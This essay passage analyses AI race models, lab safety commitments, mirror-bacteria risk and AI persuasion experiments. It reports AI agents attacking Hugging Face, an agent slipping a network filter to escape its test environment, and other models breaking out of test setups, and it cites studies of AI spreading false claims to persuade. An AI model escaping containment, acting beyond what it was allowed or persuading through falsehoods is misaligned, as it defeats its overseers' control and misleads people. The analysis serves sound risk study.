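Now suppose that every team knows every team's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the next team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the runner-up can win only by going below s − Δ, so winning is worth at most s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The runner-up therefore stops competing once the leader's safety level falls to Δ/e. A leader that is 0.2 ahead of a team with an enmity of 1 must lower its safety level to 0.2 to stop that team from competing, which means an 80 per cent chance of disaster.

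The table applies the model's formulas to a race in which μ is 2.

| Teams | Enmity | Risk if teams know nothing | Risk if each knows its own capability | Risk if all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1/3 | 0% | 15% | 16% |
| 5 | 1/3 | 0% | 29% | 33% |

Armstrong and his co-authors were surprised that the race becomes more dangerous when teams know their own capabilities or their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a particular reason to skimp on safety. But when enmity is low and skill matters little, knowing rivals' capabilities can make the race safer.

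Adding teams can also make the race safer when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. With an enmity of 0.5 and μ at 6, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 2.1 to 0.5 per cent, because only weak teams take risks in this case and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

Every team in the model has the same enmity, so none is inherently more reckless. But if enmity differs, the same payoffs can produce a surrender like A's. Suppose a leader with an enmity of 1/3 is 0.2 ahead of a rival with an enmity of 1, and has to fix its safety level first. To win, the leader must lower its safety level to 0.2, and winning would then be worth 0.2 to it. If the leader takes full precautions instead, the rival wins with a safety level just under 0.8, an outcome worth about 0.53 to the leader. The more capable team therefore does better by letting the reckless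 one win.

Some evidence suggests that people behave like the runner-up in this model. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which players repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe moves paid more immediately and brought faster progress, but raised the player's own chance of a setback after winning or tying. Players took more risks when they fell behind. The setback hurt only the player who took the risk, so the experiment doesn't measure how willing people are to endanger everyone else.

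### When rivals can watch each other

In the 2013 model, each team chooses its safety level once, so no team can slow down when a rival does. The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh have since studied races in which firms can respond to each other, and in these races knowing about the rival usually helps.

In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), two firms each advance their technology until they choose to stop for good. Each firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's, and the risk of disaster lasts until both stop. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past the point where it would want to stop even if its rival's technology stayed frozen. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop too. If the firms take too long to learn that a rival has stopped, both may continue forever, which makes disaster certain.

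The firms may also suspect each other of being a "crazy type" that never stops. If trust is low enough, every equilibrium (a set of plans that neither firm gains by changing alone) ends in disaster, even if both firms are sensible. With moderate trust, the firms may either stop at once or race to disaster. With high trust, two sensible firms are very unlikely to race forever. So the belief that a rival is probably like B can do harm even when the belief is wrong.

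Faster detection doesn't always help in this model. At moderate levels of trust, it can lead each firm to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself. Stopping immediately becomes worthwhile again only when detection is even faster.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, allow firms to pause and start again. Safety research advances at a steady fraction g of the firms' top speed, and disaster can happen only while the leading firm's AI is ahead of it. Let k be the rate at which both firms' profits grow if both go at top speed. If the hazard is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety, two firms that start level with safety both do better by keeping pace with it than by racing when the hazard is at least

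(1 − g) × k

For example, suppose profits grow by 4 per cent a year if both firms race, and safety research advances at half its top speed. Racing would then earn the firms more as long as the chance of disaster was below about 2 per cent a year. The firms accept this high risk because the model counts a disaster only as the loss of their profits.

Even above this level, there is a range of hazards at which both racing and restraint are equilibria, and only a hazard above that range rules out racing. Restraint is also harder to keep up if a firm can hide its progress for a while, because it can build a larger lead before its rival responds. This finding is the opposite of the 2013 result, and it seems more relevant to companies that compete for years and can change speed than to a race decided by one choice.

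### More competitors, and a speed limit for all of them

Newer models mostly agree with the 2013 model that crowded races are dangerous. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that above a critical number of competitors, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) even though they expect achieving it to leave them worse off. *The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) describes similar conditions under which rivals deploy AGI early despite its negative expected value, and smaller disasters along the way fail to deter them.

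*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much competition speeds up AI development. Its model covers the period between AI that can automate machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three competing labs take 18 months to get through this period, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If each lab had the same limit on the computing power it could use to make AI more capable, the period would last 69 months and the risk would fall to about 4 per cent.

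Each lab races because arriving early makes it more likely to win a commercial prize, while it bears only part of the danger it adds. In the main scenario, removing the contest for the prize eliminates more than nine tenths of the extra risk from racing compared with the common limit. Making every lab spend a quarter of its computing power on safety helps much less, and leaves the risk at 54 per cent if the labs still choose their own speed.

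The figures are illustrative. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing labs in the model would choose the assumed speed. The model is more useful for comparing policies than for predicting dates.

In Gan's model, if a single lab adopts the common limit on its own, its rivals slow down only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the reduction in risk. The model therefore implies that a lab that wants everyone to survive should spend its effort on getting a rule for all labs.

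Gan also finds that labs would slow to the coordinated pace if they all published their discoveries immediately. No lab could then get ahead, because each would have whatever the others discovered. In the 2013 model, however, equally capable teams can still get ahead by skimping on safety, which makes a race between them the most dangerous kind. Real companies publish late and keep some of their research private, so they remain closer to the 2013 model's dangerous case.

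Whether governments can agree on a limit depends partly on how much they fear each other. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models countries that either pause completely or race with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. It treats losing to a rival and losing control of AI as separate outcomes, so a country can care more about avoiding the second than about winning. A government that thinks both are equally bad is in B's position, but one that thinks losing control is much worse has a selfish reason to accept a moratorium.

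### A promise that depends on rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out its safety rules, takes the behavior of rivals into account. It defines two levels of dangerous capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model with "High" capability significantly increases existing risks of severe harm and needs safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability could create a new kind of threat, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

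The clause on rivals applies if another developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm this rigorously. It could then "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require", but only under these conditions:

- OpenAI judges that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
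- Its safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's, and it shares information to support this claim.

OpenAI's blog post summarizing the rules, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, mentions only a rival that releases such a system. The framework's own wording is broader, but OpenAI would find it much harder to confirm what a rival was building in private.

The clause makes most sense for misuse, because OpenAI's refusals protect people less if terrorists can already get help from a rival's unguarded model. It makes much less sense for AI that might escape control, because a second dangerous AI adds to the danger of the first. In that case, OpenAI would have trouble meeting its own condition about overall risk.

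Armstrong and his co-authors describe a race to the bottom in which each team lowers its precautions a little in response to the others. Two companies that both followed OpenAI's clause couldn't lower their precautions in this way, since each would have to stay more protective than the other. But one developer without such a rule could set a low standard that everyone else could then approach. The clause therefore limits how far OpenAI may follow a reckless rival, but it doesn't remove the incentive to do so.

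### What OpenAI's pauses cost

The commitment to halt development soon faced a test. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's AI agents attacked the AI startup Hugging Face, and OpenAI found early evidence that its coming model, Astra, might have Critical cybersecurity abilities. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, reports that the company responded by pausing reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behavior, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold for longer.

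The pause was only partial. OpenAI continued some Astra training under the strictest security rules and kept running smaller experiments. Its main rival, Anthropic, did not immediately follow. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's view that its commitment to safe scaling hadn't changed and that its guardrails prevented the kind of behavior that might call for such a pause.

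OpenAI paused training again in September. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (北京商报 [Beijing Business Today], 2026) reports that on September 20 an agent used a gap in its network traffic filter to reach a public chatbot outside its test environment. The monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and people learned of it three minutes later. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) notes that OpenAI had upgraded its security after the Hugging Face attack, but not by enough. OpenAI later said the second pause lasted from September 20 to October 1.

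OpenAI wrote in August that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It gave no total, but some of the losses are known. The company lost two weeks of some training and then another 11 days, and it decided not to restart the training run in which the September escape happened. It also estimates that monitoring an AI uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as running it.

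There is little sign that OpenAI lost customers. ChatGPT and its developer service kept running during the second pause. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that demand for Astra was so heavy in September that OpenAI temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 Pro plan. With more customers than it could serve, OpenAI wouldn't lose many by delaying its next model for two weeks.

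Gan's formulas give a rough estimate of the delay. If a lab stops research for two weeks at the start of the 18-month period, it finishes only about five days later, because its stock of computers keeps growing during the pause. Losing a fifth of its research computing throughout would delay it by about 1.3 months. OpenAI's monitoring should cause a shorter delay than that, because the 20 per cent applies only to the work it monitors.

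In Ryan Greenblatt's example of a close race between two evenly matched teams, where neither is more than three months ahead, a delay of 1.3 months would cut the careful team's chance of finishing first from 50 to 28 per cent. Continuous monitoring is therefore probably a larger handicap than the pauses that made the news.

In a race, though, a company's setbacks matter relative to its rivals', and Anthropic had setbacks too. After its models broke out of test environments run by outside partners, it moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work and paused nonessential training, according to the same Chinese report. If every leading company has such accidents and responds to them, a careful one falls less far behind than its own setbacks suggest.

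The pauses may also have made OpenAI's rivals slightly more willing to trust it. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm's willingness to stop depends on whether it believes the other firm would stop too, and a public pause is some evidence of that. The evidence is weaker than if OpenAI had given up a lead, because it stopped to repair its security and resumed within weeks.

Company leaders have said they would prefer to slow down together. In January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too, and he answered "I think so". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed but thought such a deal would be very hard to enforce. By September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was discussing a voluntary pause coordinated with rival labs.

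The US government hasn't provided the enforcement. President Donald Trump said that the country would not be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Days later, six leading AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan points out that the accord has no penalties and no limit on speed, so each company still gains as much as before by going faster.

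### Accidental and deliberate extinction

Christiano thinks recklessness is a small problem for strategy-stealing, because extinction is easier to cause deliberately than by accident. If he is right, by the time an owner could gain much by risking everyone's death, somebody could probably kill everyone on purpose, so deliberate threats would matter more than accidents.

Deliberate extinction may be rare even if it is easy to cause, because somebody has to be willing to carry it out. An accident can happen when competitors merely accept the risk. Every firm in the race models would rather survive, yet in some of the models disaster is still certain. OpenAI's summer incidents came nowhere near extinction, but they were accidents of this type, because the agents did things that nobody had asked them to do.

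*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) explains why earlier arms races are a poor guide to a race to build AI far more intelligent than people. Earlier races carried the dangers of falling behind and of starting a war. An AI race adds the danger that the winner loses control of what it has built. The AI could then cause a catastrophe that no person chose, unlike a nuclear strike, which someone decides to launch.

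Christiano's argument is more convincing if AI already does what its owners want. He treats the failure to build such AI as a separate problem, and the most important one. If that problem were solved, the remaining accidents would be things like wars that escalate by mistake, which would plausibly be less likely than a deliberate attack to cause extinction.

The present race is largely about whether AI will be obedient at all. Pressing the button today means training a more capable system before knowing how to control it, so recklessness is one way the most important failure, disobedient AI, could happen. Recklessness could also affect the later contest between owners of obedient AI, because a developer who gambles and gets an obedient AI starts with a lead over everyone who waited to be sure.

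## A plague that harms people but not machines

In the button game, ruin is equally final for both players. A real disaster might spare one of them, because machines can survive many things that kill people, including every infectious disease. This gives a human-centered owner a liability that a rival such as a paperclip-maximizing AI lacks. The owner has to keep people alive because it cares about them. Its AI may also need them alive to tell it what they want, which they are still working out.

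Part of this liability is *upkeep*, meaning what people need even when nobody is attacking them, such as food, clean air and a tolerable climate. The rest is *exposure*, the opportunity that human bodies give an attacker. Greenblatt says that keeping humans alive takes only a tiny fraction of an owner's resources. He is right about upkeep, at least in a large economy, but exposure could require far more.

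### Feeding people and keeping the planet livable

A person who eats about 2,000 kilocalories a day uses energy at a rate of roughly 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 0.8 terawatts (trillion watts) of food energy. Humanity uses roughly 20 terawatts for factories, transport, heating and everything else, and more than 170,000 terawatts of sunlight reach the Earth.

Growing food takes much more energy than the food contains. If only half a per cent of the sunlight that falls on a field ends up as food people eat, feeding everyone takes 160 terawatts of sunlight, which is still only about a thousandth of the total.

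If the population stays the same, so does the cost of feeding it, however large the economy gets. Say an owner starts with holdings K₀, which grow at rate g, and spends a fixed amount u on upkeep each year. In the long run, upkeep costs the owner a fraction

u / (g × K₀)

of what they would otherwise have had. If upkeep takes 2 per cent of the starting holdings each year and growth is 50 per cent a year, the owner ends up 4 per cent behind a rival with no people to feed, and stays 4 per cent behind. This is a one-time loss of the kind Christiano expects. But if growth is only 4 per cent a year, the same upkeep costs the owner half of everything, and at 2 per cent the owner never grows at all. Upkeep is cheap only if the economy grows quickly.

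Fast growth could itself make the planet unlivable. An economy without people could cover farmland with solar panels, let smog build up, and let temperatures rise as far as its machines could withstand. In a comment under *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano guessed that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by only a billionth to a trillionth. But he added that an AI developing as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat and kill many people as a side effect. He thought it hard to estimate how much the AI would have to slow down to avoid this.

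Waste heat gives some idea of the limit, since nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. Solar power adds less heat because the Earth would have absorbed much of that sunlight anyway. About 1,100 terawatts of extra heat, roughly 55 times present energy use, would warm the planet about as much as the carbon dioxide people have added to the air so far. An economy that doubled its energy use every year would reach that level in about six years. At that point, a human-centered owner would have to move heavy industry into space or stop expanding on Earth, while a rival could continue until its computers overheated.

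The resulting delay might be only a few years. That hardly matters if the contest is over distant galaxies and faster probes can make up for a late start, but it could decide the outcome if whoever dominates the Earth first can stop everyone else from leaving.

### The warning about mirror bacteria

Exposure is harder to estimate because it depends on what an attacker could do. Biologists have described one extreme possibility, *mirror bacteria*. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right glove, and all known life uses the same set of forms. Mirror bacteria would be artificial bacteria that use the opposite set. Nobody has made any, and Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) urged in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that nobody should.

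Some of the 38 scientists behind this warning had once hoped to create mirror bacteria, and most at first doubted that the danger was serious. They came to think that immune systems, which evolved to recognize the usual forms, might largely miss the mirrored ones, and that natural predators might not keep the bacteria in check. They couldn't rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

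Saying that a disaster can't be ruled out is much weaker than predicting one. *The promise and peril of mirror bacteria* describes the behavior of such organisms as still uncertain, and discusses opportunities as well as risks. No mirror bacterium exists to study, but Cooper and Sweere (2026), in *Microbial Primer*, point out that researchers have studied mirror-image molecules for decades, which makes the risk clearer than it usually is for a hypothetical technology. Two of the original scientists, writing for Think Global Health, estimate that the first mirror bacteria are 10 to 30 years away.

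A plague can't infect machines, so a rival that relies only on them, and not on people, crops or animals, would lose nothing by releasing one. The human-centered owner couldn't usefully copy this attack, because a second plague would only kill more of the people the owner wants to protect. The strategy-stealing assumption therefore holds here only if the owner can prevent the attack, or defend against it, with about as many resources as the rival needs to carry it out.

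Prevention looks promising today because every government has a population to protect. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, argue that containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds, and that there would be few reliable warning signs. They want the United States to commit to never developing mirror life, even if it suspects others are doing so, and to work with scientific competitors, especially China. In their view, working only with allies could provoke the competition everybody needs to avoid, and secrecy would be unworkable and destabilizing.

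This plan depends on a danger that all sides share. An AI that doesn't need living things has no reason to join such an agreement. A human growth maximizer has some reason to join, because even a tycoon who cares about nobody else is vulnerable to a plague, but the tycoon needs protection for only one person.

### Protecting a few people or everyone

Doctors could probably treat some infections. Cooper and Sweere expect certain existing antibiotics to work against mirror bacteria. But antibiotics normally rely on the immune system to finish clearing an infection, so every patient might be like someone with a severe immune deficiency. Cooper and Sweere call control of the wider environment "close to hopeless", because nobody could treat all the places where the bacteria might live. Adamala and colleagues expected countermeasures to prevent only a fraction of the harm.

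Physical barriers don't depend on knowing the microbe. *The four pillars*, a plan for surviving the worst biological attacks, starts from the fact that any pathogen must physically enter a body to harm it. Its four parts are protective equipment, buildings with barriers and sterilization, early detection of any pathogen, and rapid development of medical treatments. Essential workers would get respirators early so that industry could keep running and make more equipment for everyone else. Filters and germ-killing ultraviolet lamps would clean the air in buildings.

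Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who ran the biosecurity program at the foundation Open Philanthropy, told the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours that some of these defenses could be surprisingly affordable, at least as a way to buy time for more expensive ones. His team thinks the plan could cut the risk of the worst biological catastrophes by at least half.

Detection would most help people who already have somewhere safe to go, and it would have to work on organisms nobody has seen. *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for 'mirror life' bio-hazards* (2026) proposes a test that uses light whose electric field rotates clockwise or counterclockwise, depending on the handedness of the molecules that emit it.

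*Last Line of Defense*, summarized in *A mirror bio shelter might cost as little as $10,000*, proposes shelters that pass incoming air through several filters in a row, aiming to let in only one particle in a hundred trillion. Two filters that each let through one in ten million would achieve this if they worked independently. *Last Line of Defense* expresses moderate confidence in the engineering and the cost, and less confidence in its predictions of how the threat would develop. The summary still favors putting most effort into prevention.

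The two reasons for keeping people alive lead to very different costs. The costs in the table are based on one $10,000 shelter per person, and the first two groups are only illustrative.

| Whom the owner shelters | People | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Enough people to tell the AI what humans want | 1,000 | $10 million |
| Workers who keep essential industry running | 10 million | $100 billion |
| Everyone | 8 billion | $80 trillion |

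An owner who needs people only to give instructions can protect enough of them for the price of a large house, while one who cares about everyone would have to spend most of a year's world economic output on shelters, before paying for food, water and repairs. If four people could share each shelter, the total would fall to $20 trillion.

Food may be a bigger problem than air. A commenter on *Last Line of Defense* thought the main threat from mirror bacteria was the harm they might do to ecosystems and the food supply, which shelters don't protect. Supporters of shelters reply that such a disaster would probably unfold slowly, so governments could prepare to manufacture shelters but delay building them. They also present shelters as a temporary way to keep more people alive until they can live outside again. But if the bacteria never went away, the shelters would need working filters indefinitely.

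Greenblatt accepts that matching a rival might in principle require living in a sealed shelter. The strategy-stealing assumption would still hold in a narrow sense, because the owner would survive and keep gathering resources. But people who spend decades in a shelter lose much of what they wanted the resources for.

Christiano's extreme option is to store people and revive them later. The owner would give up very little influence by doing this, because stored people need no farmland and the AI could protect them almost as it protects its own data. But nobody would be awake to correct the AI. The owner would be relying entirely on the AI to predict what people want and to revive them as promised. Nobody can yet revive a stored person, so the option would not help against a plague that comes soon.

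### Machines have weak points too

Machines need electricity, cooling, spare parts and networks. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, and all of them depend on one Dutch company, ASML, for the equipment that prints the finest patterns. A chip factory takes years to build. If a machine-centered rival lost its chip supply or its power, it would stop growing and its existing computers would gradually wear out.

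The rival would also need human workers until robots could run the power plants and factories. A plague before then would shut down the rival's computers too. The threat becomes one-sided only once machines can repair and replace themselves without human labor.

From then on, machines could recover from a disaster much faster than people. The world's population grew by about 2 per cent a year at its fastest, in the 1960s. Suppose people can match that rate again, while machines double their numbers every year. The last column adds five years for the machines to rebuild their factories before they can start to multiply.

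| Share lost | Years for people to recover | Years for machines to recover | Years if factories must be rebuilt first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 35 | 1 | 6 |
| 90% | 115 | 3.3 | 8.3 |
| 99% | 230 | 6.6 | 11.6 |

Even these figures understate the human side's losses. A data center restored from backups is as good as the old one, but a population that regains its former size after a century consists of different people, so its regrowth doesn't make up for the loss to an owner who cared about those who died.

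A human-centered owner also has machines. If both sides depend equally on chips and electricity, each can damage the other's supply about as easily, so neither gains much advantage. But only the human-centered owner is trying to protect people, so a rival might also use threats against them for blackmail.

People do have one advantage over an AI. Some of them can live without computers, so humanity would survive the loss of every data center and chip factory, while an AI would not. But most people depend on electricity for clean water and on industry for fertilizer, so a collapse of the machine economy would starve a great many of them. Someone who cares about those people can hardly choose that as a plan.

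### Whether attack is easier than defense

In January 2022, Steven Byrnes argued that AIs which escape human control would have "asymmetric advantages" over well-behaved ones. He wrote that escaped AIs could steal resources and cause wars, pandemics and blackouts. They also wouldn't have to get many people with different views to agree before acting. Most of these advantages come from what the well-behaved AIs' owners refuse to do or need to protect. Blackouts are an exception, because they would also hurt an attacker that used the same power grid.

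*AI offense-defense balance in a multipolar world* argues more generally that attackers often win because they need only one success, while a defender must secure many weak points. If a defense stops 99 per cent of attacks and the attacker makes 100 independent attempts, the chance that it stops them all is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent.

But defenders can also improve their chances by using several layers. Suppose an attack must get past four layers, and each stops 90 per cent of the attacks that reach it. If the layers fail independently, only one attack in 10,000 gets through, and the chance of stopping all 100 attacks rises to 99 per cent. *The four pillars* relies on this kind of layering. Real layers often fail together, though, as when a blackout turns off the filters, lamps and detectors.

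The relative size of the two sides also matters. Let r be the cost of defending against an attack divided by the cost of carrying it out. If the two sides have equal resources, the attacker gains relative to the defender whenever r is above 1. If the defender has 99 times the attacker's resources, r must be above 99, because otherwise the attacker spends at least as large a share of its wealth as the defender does. In that case, an attack that forced the defender to build the $80 trillion shelters would favor the attacker if it cost less than about $800 billion. For most attacks on other targets, such as burglary or hacking, r is probably far below 99, but for an attack on every living body it might be that high.

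Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, makes the best case for defense in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He was answering a scenario in which a superhuman AI kills nearly everyone with engineered diseases and then fills the planet with factories. Buterin argues that if the strongest AI can turn forests and fields into factories and solar farms by 2030, the second-strongest can surely put sensors, lamps and filters in buildings by then. He also suggests more speculative defenses, such as tiny air filters inside the nose and lungs, and instructions that tune a person's immune system to each new disease as soon as somebody discovers it. If people could move their minds into machines, they could replace their bodies with robots.

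One reader objected that the best AIs in the scenario are all allied, so they could refuse to build the defenses or build them badly. This is a serious objection to Buterin's use of the argument, but it is much weaker when the AIs belong to rival owners. Under the strategy-stealing assumption, the human-centered owner has an obedient AI as capable as the rival's, which is the kind of AI Buterin needs. The owner still has to install the defenses before the attack, when they may look like a waste of money.

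Many people who work on biosecurity think that attackers now have the advantage but that technology could reverse it. *You don't understand the offense-defense balance* mentions Rosalind Biodefense, an OpenAI program to speed up defensive work in biology. The piece warns that the idea of a balance rests partly on a misunderstanding, but it agrees that people use more defenses when they are cheaper.

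Mirror bacteria are a hard case for Buterin because lamps and filters can protect buildings but not fields. The owner would have to grow food indoors, which no country could do for its whole population today. If half a per cent of the electricity used by grow lights ended up as energy in the food people ate, feeding eight billion people would take 160 terawatts, eight times what humanity now uses. An economy that doubled its energy supply every year could produce that much in three years. After six years, food would take only an eighth of the supply, although waste heat would by then be close to becoming a problem too. People would therefore be most exposed in the early years of rapid growth, when a rival's machines might already manage without people but the owner wouldn't yet have enough energy to grow everyone's food indoors. Until then, the owner's safety would depend mostly on nobody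 making such an organism.

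## Persuading the owner instead of outcompeting the AI

An owner in a sealed shelter would be safe from infection but could still receive messages from a rival. If the owner's AI faithfully does what the owner wants, the rival can redirect the AI by changing the owner's aims, without having to beat the AI itself.

Christiano lists two problems of this kind: a rival may manipulate a particular owner, and some values may be easier to argue people into than others. People who hold the more persuasive values can gain influence by winning converts, and everyone else will find this hard to copy, however capable their AI is. If the converts convert others, the advantage works like a higher growth rate.

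El-Sayed and Brown (2024) distinguish rational persuasion, which relies on relevant facts and sound reasoning, from manipulation, which exploits people's biases or misrepresents the facts. An owner would usually want protection from manipulation, but might be glad to have heard a good argument. Even without manipulation, it is a problem for strategy-stealing if some values are easier to persuade people of than others, because the less persuasive values still lose influence.

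### What one conversation can do

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues in *Science* in December 2025, reported the largest experiments on AI persuasion up to that time. In them, 76,977 UK adults each talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, then rated it again after the AI had argued for a position chosen in advance. The researchers compared their final opinions with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

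A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o, typically about nine minutes long, moved people roughly 9 points. Reading a 200-word message by the same model moved them 6.1 points.

| Change | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| A newer version of GPT-4o, about the same size but with different final training | 3.5 |
| A second model picks the reply it predicts will persuade best (open-source models) | 2.3 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
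| Ten times as much computing power in initial training | 1.6 |
| Information about the person | 0.4 |

Most of these methods are easy to copy. Picking the best reply made a small open-source model at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o, so a rival would have trouble keeping persuasive AI to itself. A rival would also gain little from having a file on every voter, at least with the personal details the researchers used.

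The more persuasive versions tended to be less accurate. Overall, 81 per cent of the models' claims were accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, the figure was 62 per cent when it was told to use facts and 78 per cent under other instructions. The researchers estimate that an AI combining the most effective methods would move people 15.9 points on average, and 26.1 points if they initially disagreed. About 30 per cent of its claims would be inaccurate.

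The falsehoods may be a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who were paid to research the issues first. The debaters shifted people's views by 8.3 points, and AI shifted them by 4.6 points more. AI also beat professional canvassers. It wrote replies of about 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practiced against it.

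### What is left months later

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months after the conversations. Among those who replied, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In the *Science* experiments, 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month.

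Changes in feelings about political opponents may fade even faster. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), Democrats felt warmer toward Republicans after a five-minute chat about how Republicans think, but most of the effect was gone within a week.

One small study suggests the opposite, and it comes closest to testing values instead of opinions. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) measured how about fifty people judged moral questions before and after a chatbot tried to influence them. Their ratings moved about 9 per cent in the chatbot's direction at first and 16 per cent after two weeks, while a neutral conversation had little effect. The sample is too small to show that the effect grew, but the study gives some reason to doubt that moral judgments always return to where they started.

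AI can also get people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation with AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. Different versions of the AI were best at changing opinions and at getting signatures. Telling the AI to provide information about the issue worked well for changing opinions but produced the fewest signatures.

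Persuasion also affected donations. In the study with professional canvassers, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision about giving.

### From an opinion to an owner's goals

The persuasion in these studies falls far short of taking over an owner's goals. Participants discussed a single policy, usually with nothing at stake, and most of the change wore off. Stronger loyalties seem harder to shift. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment in which an AI that favored Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters only 3.9 points toward her. To turn someone who wants to help people into someone who wants only growth, an AI would have to change their views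 on nearly everything they do with their money.

But a rival could talk to the owner more than once. Suppose that each conversation moves the owner 13 points and that 40 per cent of the shift remains a month later. With one conversation a month, the owner would eventually swing between about 9 and 22 points from where they started. If daily conversations had the same effect and faded at the same rate, the total shift would exceed 400 points on a 100-point scale, which is impossible, so later conversations must have less effect than the first. These experiments don't show how much less, and none of them followed people who talked with the same persuasive AI every day for a year, as an owner might with a trusted assistant.

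The rival may be able to get the owner's money without changing the owner's goals. In the petition experiments, AI changed opinions mainly among people who didn't already support the cause, but it gained signatures mainly among people who did. Similarly, an owner who wants to end poverty might be persuaded that the rival's company is the quickest way to do it, and hand over half of a fortune. The owner may regret this ten months later, but by then the rival has the money. This danger is more realistic than a change of goals, though signing a petition is much easier than giving up a fortune, and an owner with that much to lose would normally ask for advice.

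### Whether some views are easier to argue for

If AI could persuade people only of true things, a rival with a bad case would have trouble using it. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI is limited in this way in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI then argued for or against it. Fact-checking suggested that about nine in ten of the theories were false.

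| Version of GPT-4o | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Fall in belief when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 13.6 points | 12.1 points |
| Standard | 11.9 points | 12.9 points |
| Standard, told to use only accurate claims | 4.6 points | 11.0 points |

Without the instruction to be accurate, the AI was about as good at spreading false beliefs as at correcting them. Participants even thought it made better arguments when it was misleading them. In the debaters' study, accurate and inaccurate claims also persuaded people about equally well.

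The bottom row of the table is encouraging for an owner who refuses to lie. Honesty removed most of the AI's effect when it defended a false theory, but made no clear difference when it attacked one. If the facts support the human-centered owner, honesty may therefore not be much of a disadvantage in this contest.

The AI also produced large changes more often when it argued for the truth. With the safeguards removed, 16 per cent of people moved at least 40 points when the AI argued against the theory, compared with 7 per cent when it argued in its favour. This matters because a change in an owner's goals would presumably have to be large.

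False beliefs may also spread less readily from person to person. In another experiment, Costello and colleagues asked participants to write a social media post about the theory and say whether they would post it. After the AI argued against a theory, the share of people willing to post in its favor fell by 24 percentage points, and the share willing to post against it rose by 22. Arguing for a theory had much smaller effects on willingness to post, even with models that greatly increased belief.

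None of this evidence directly compares one set of values with another. People can't check whether a larger economy matters more than a kinder one the way they can check whether a government sprays chemicals from aircraft. The experiments also give little support to the idea that simple views have an advantage, since AI was most persuasive when it made a great many claims. Christiano's worry that some values may be more persuasive than others remains plausible, but the evidence doesn't show which values would gain.

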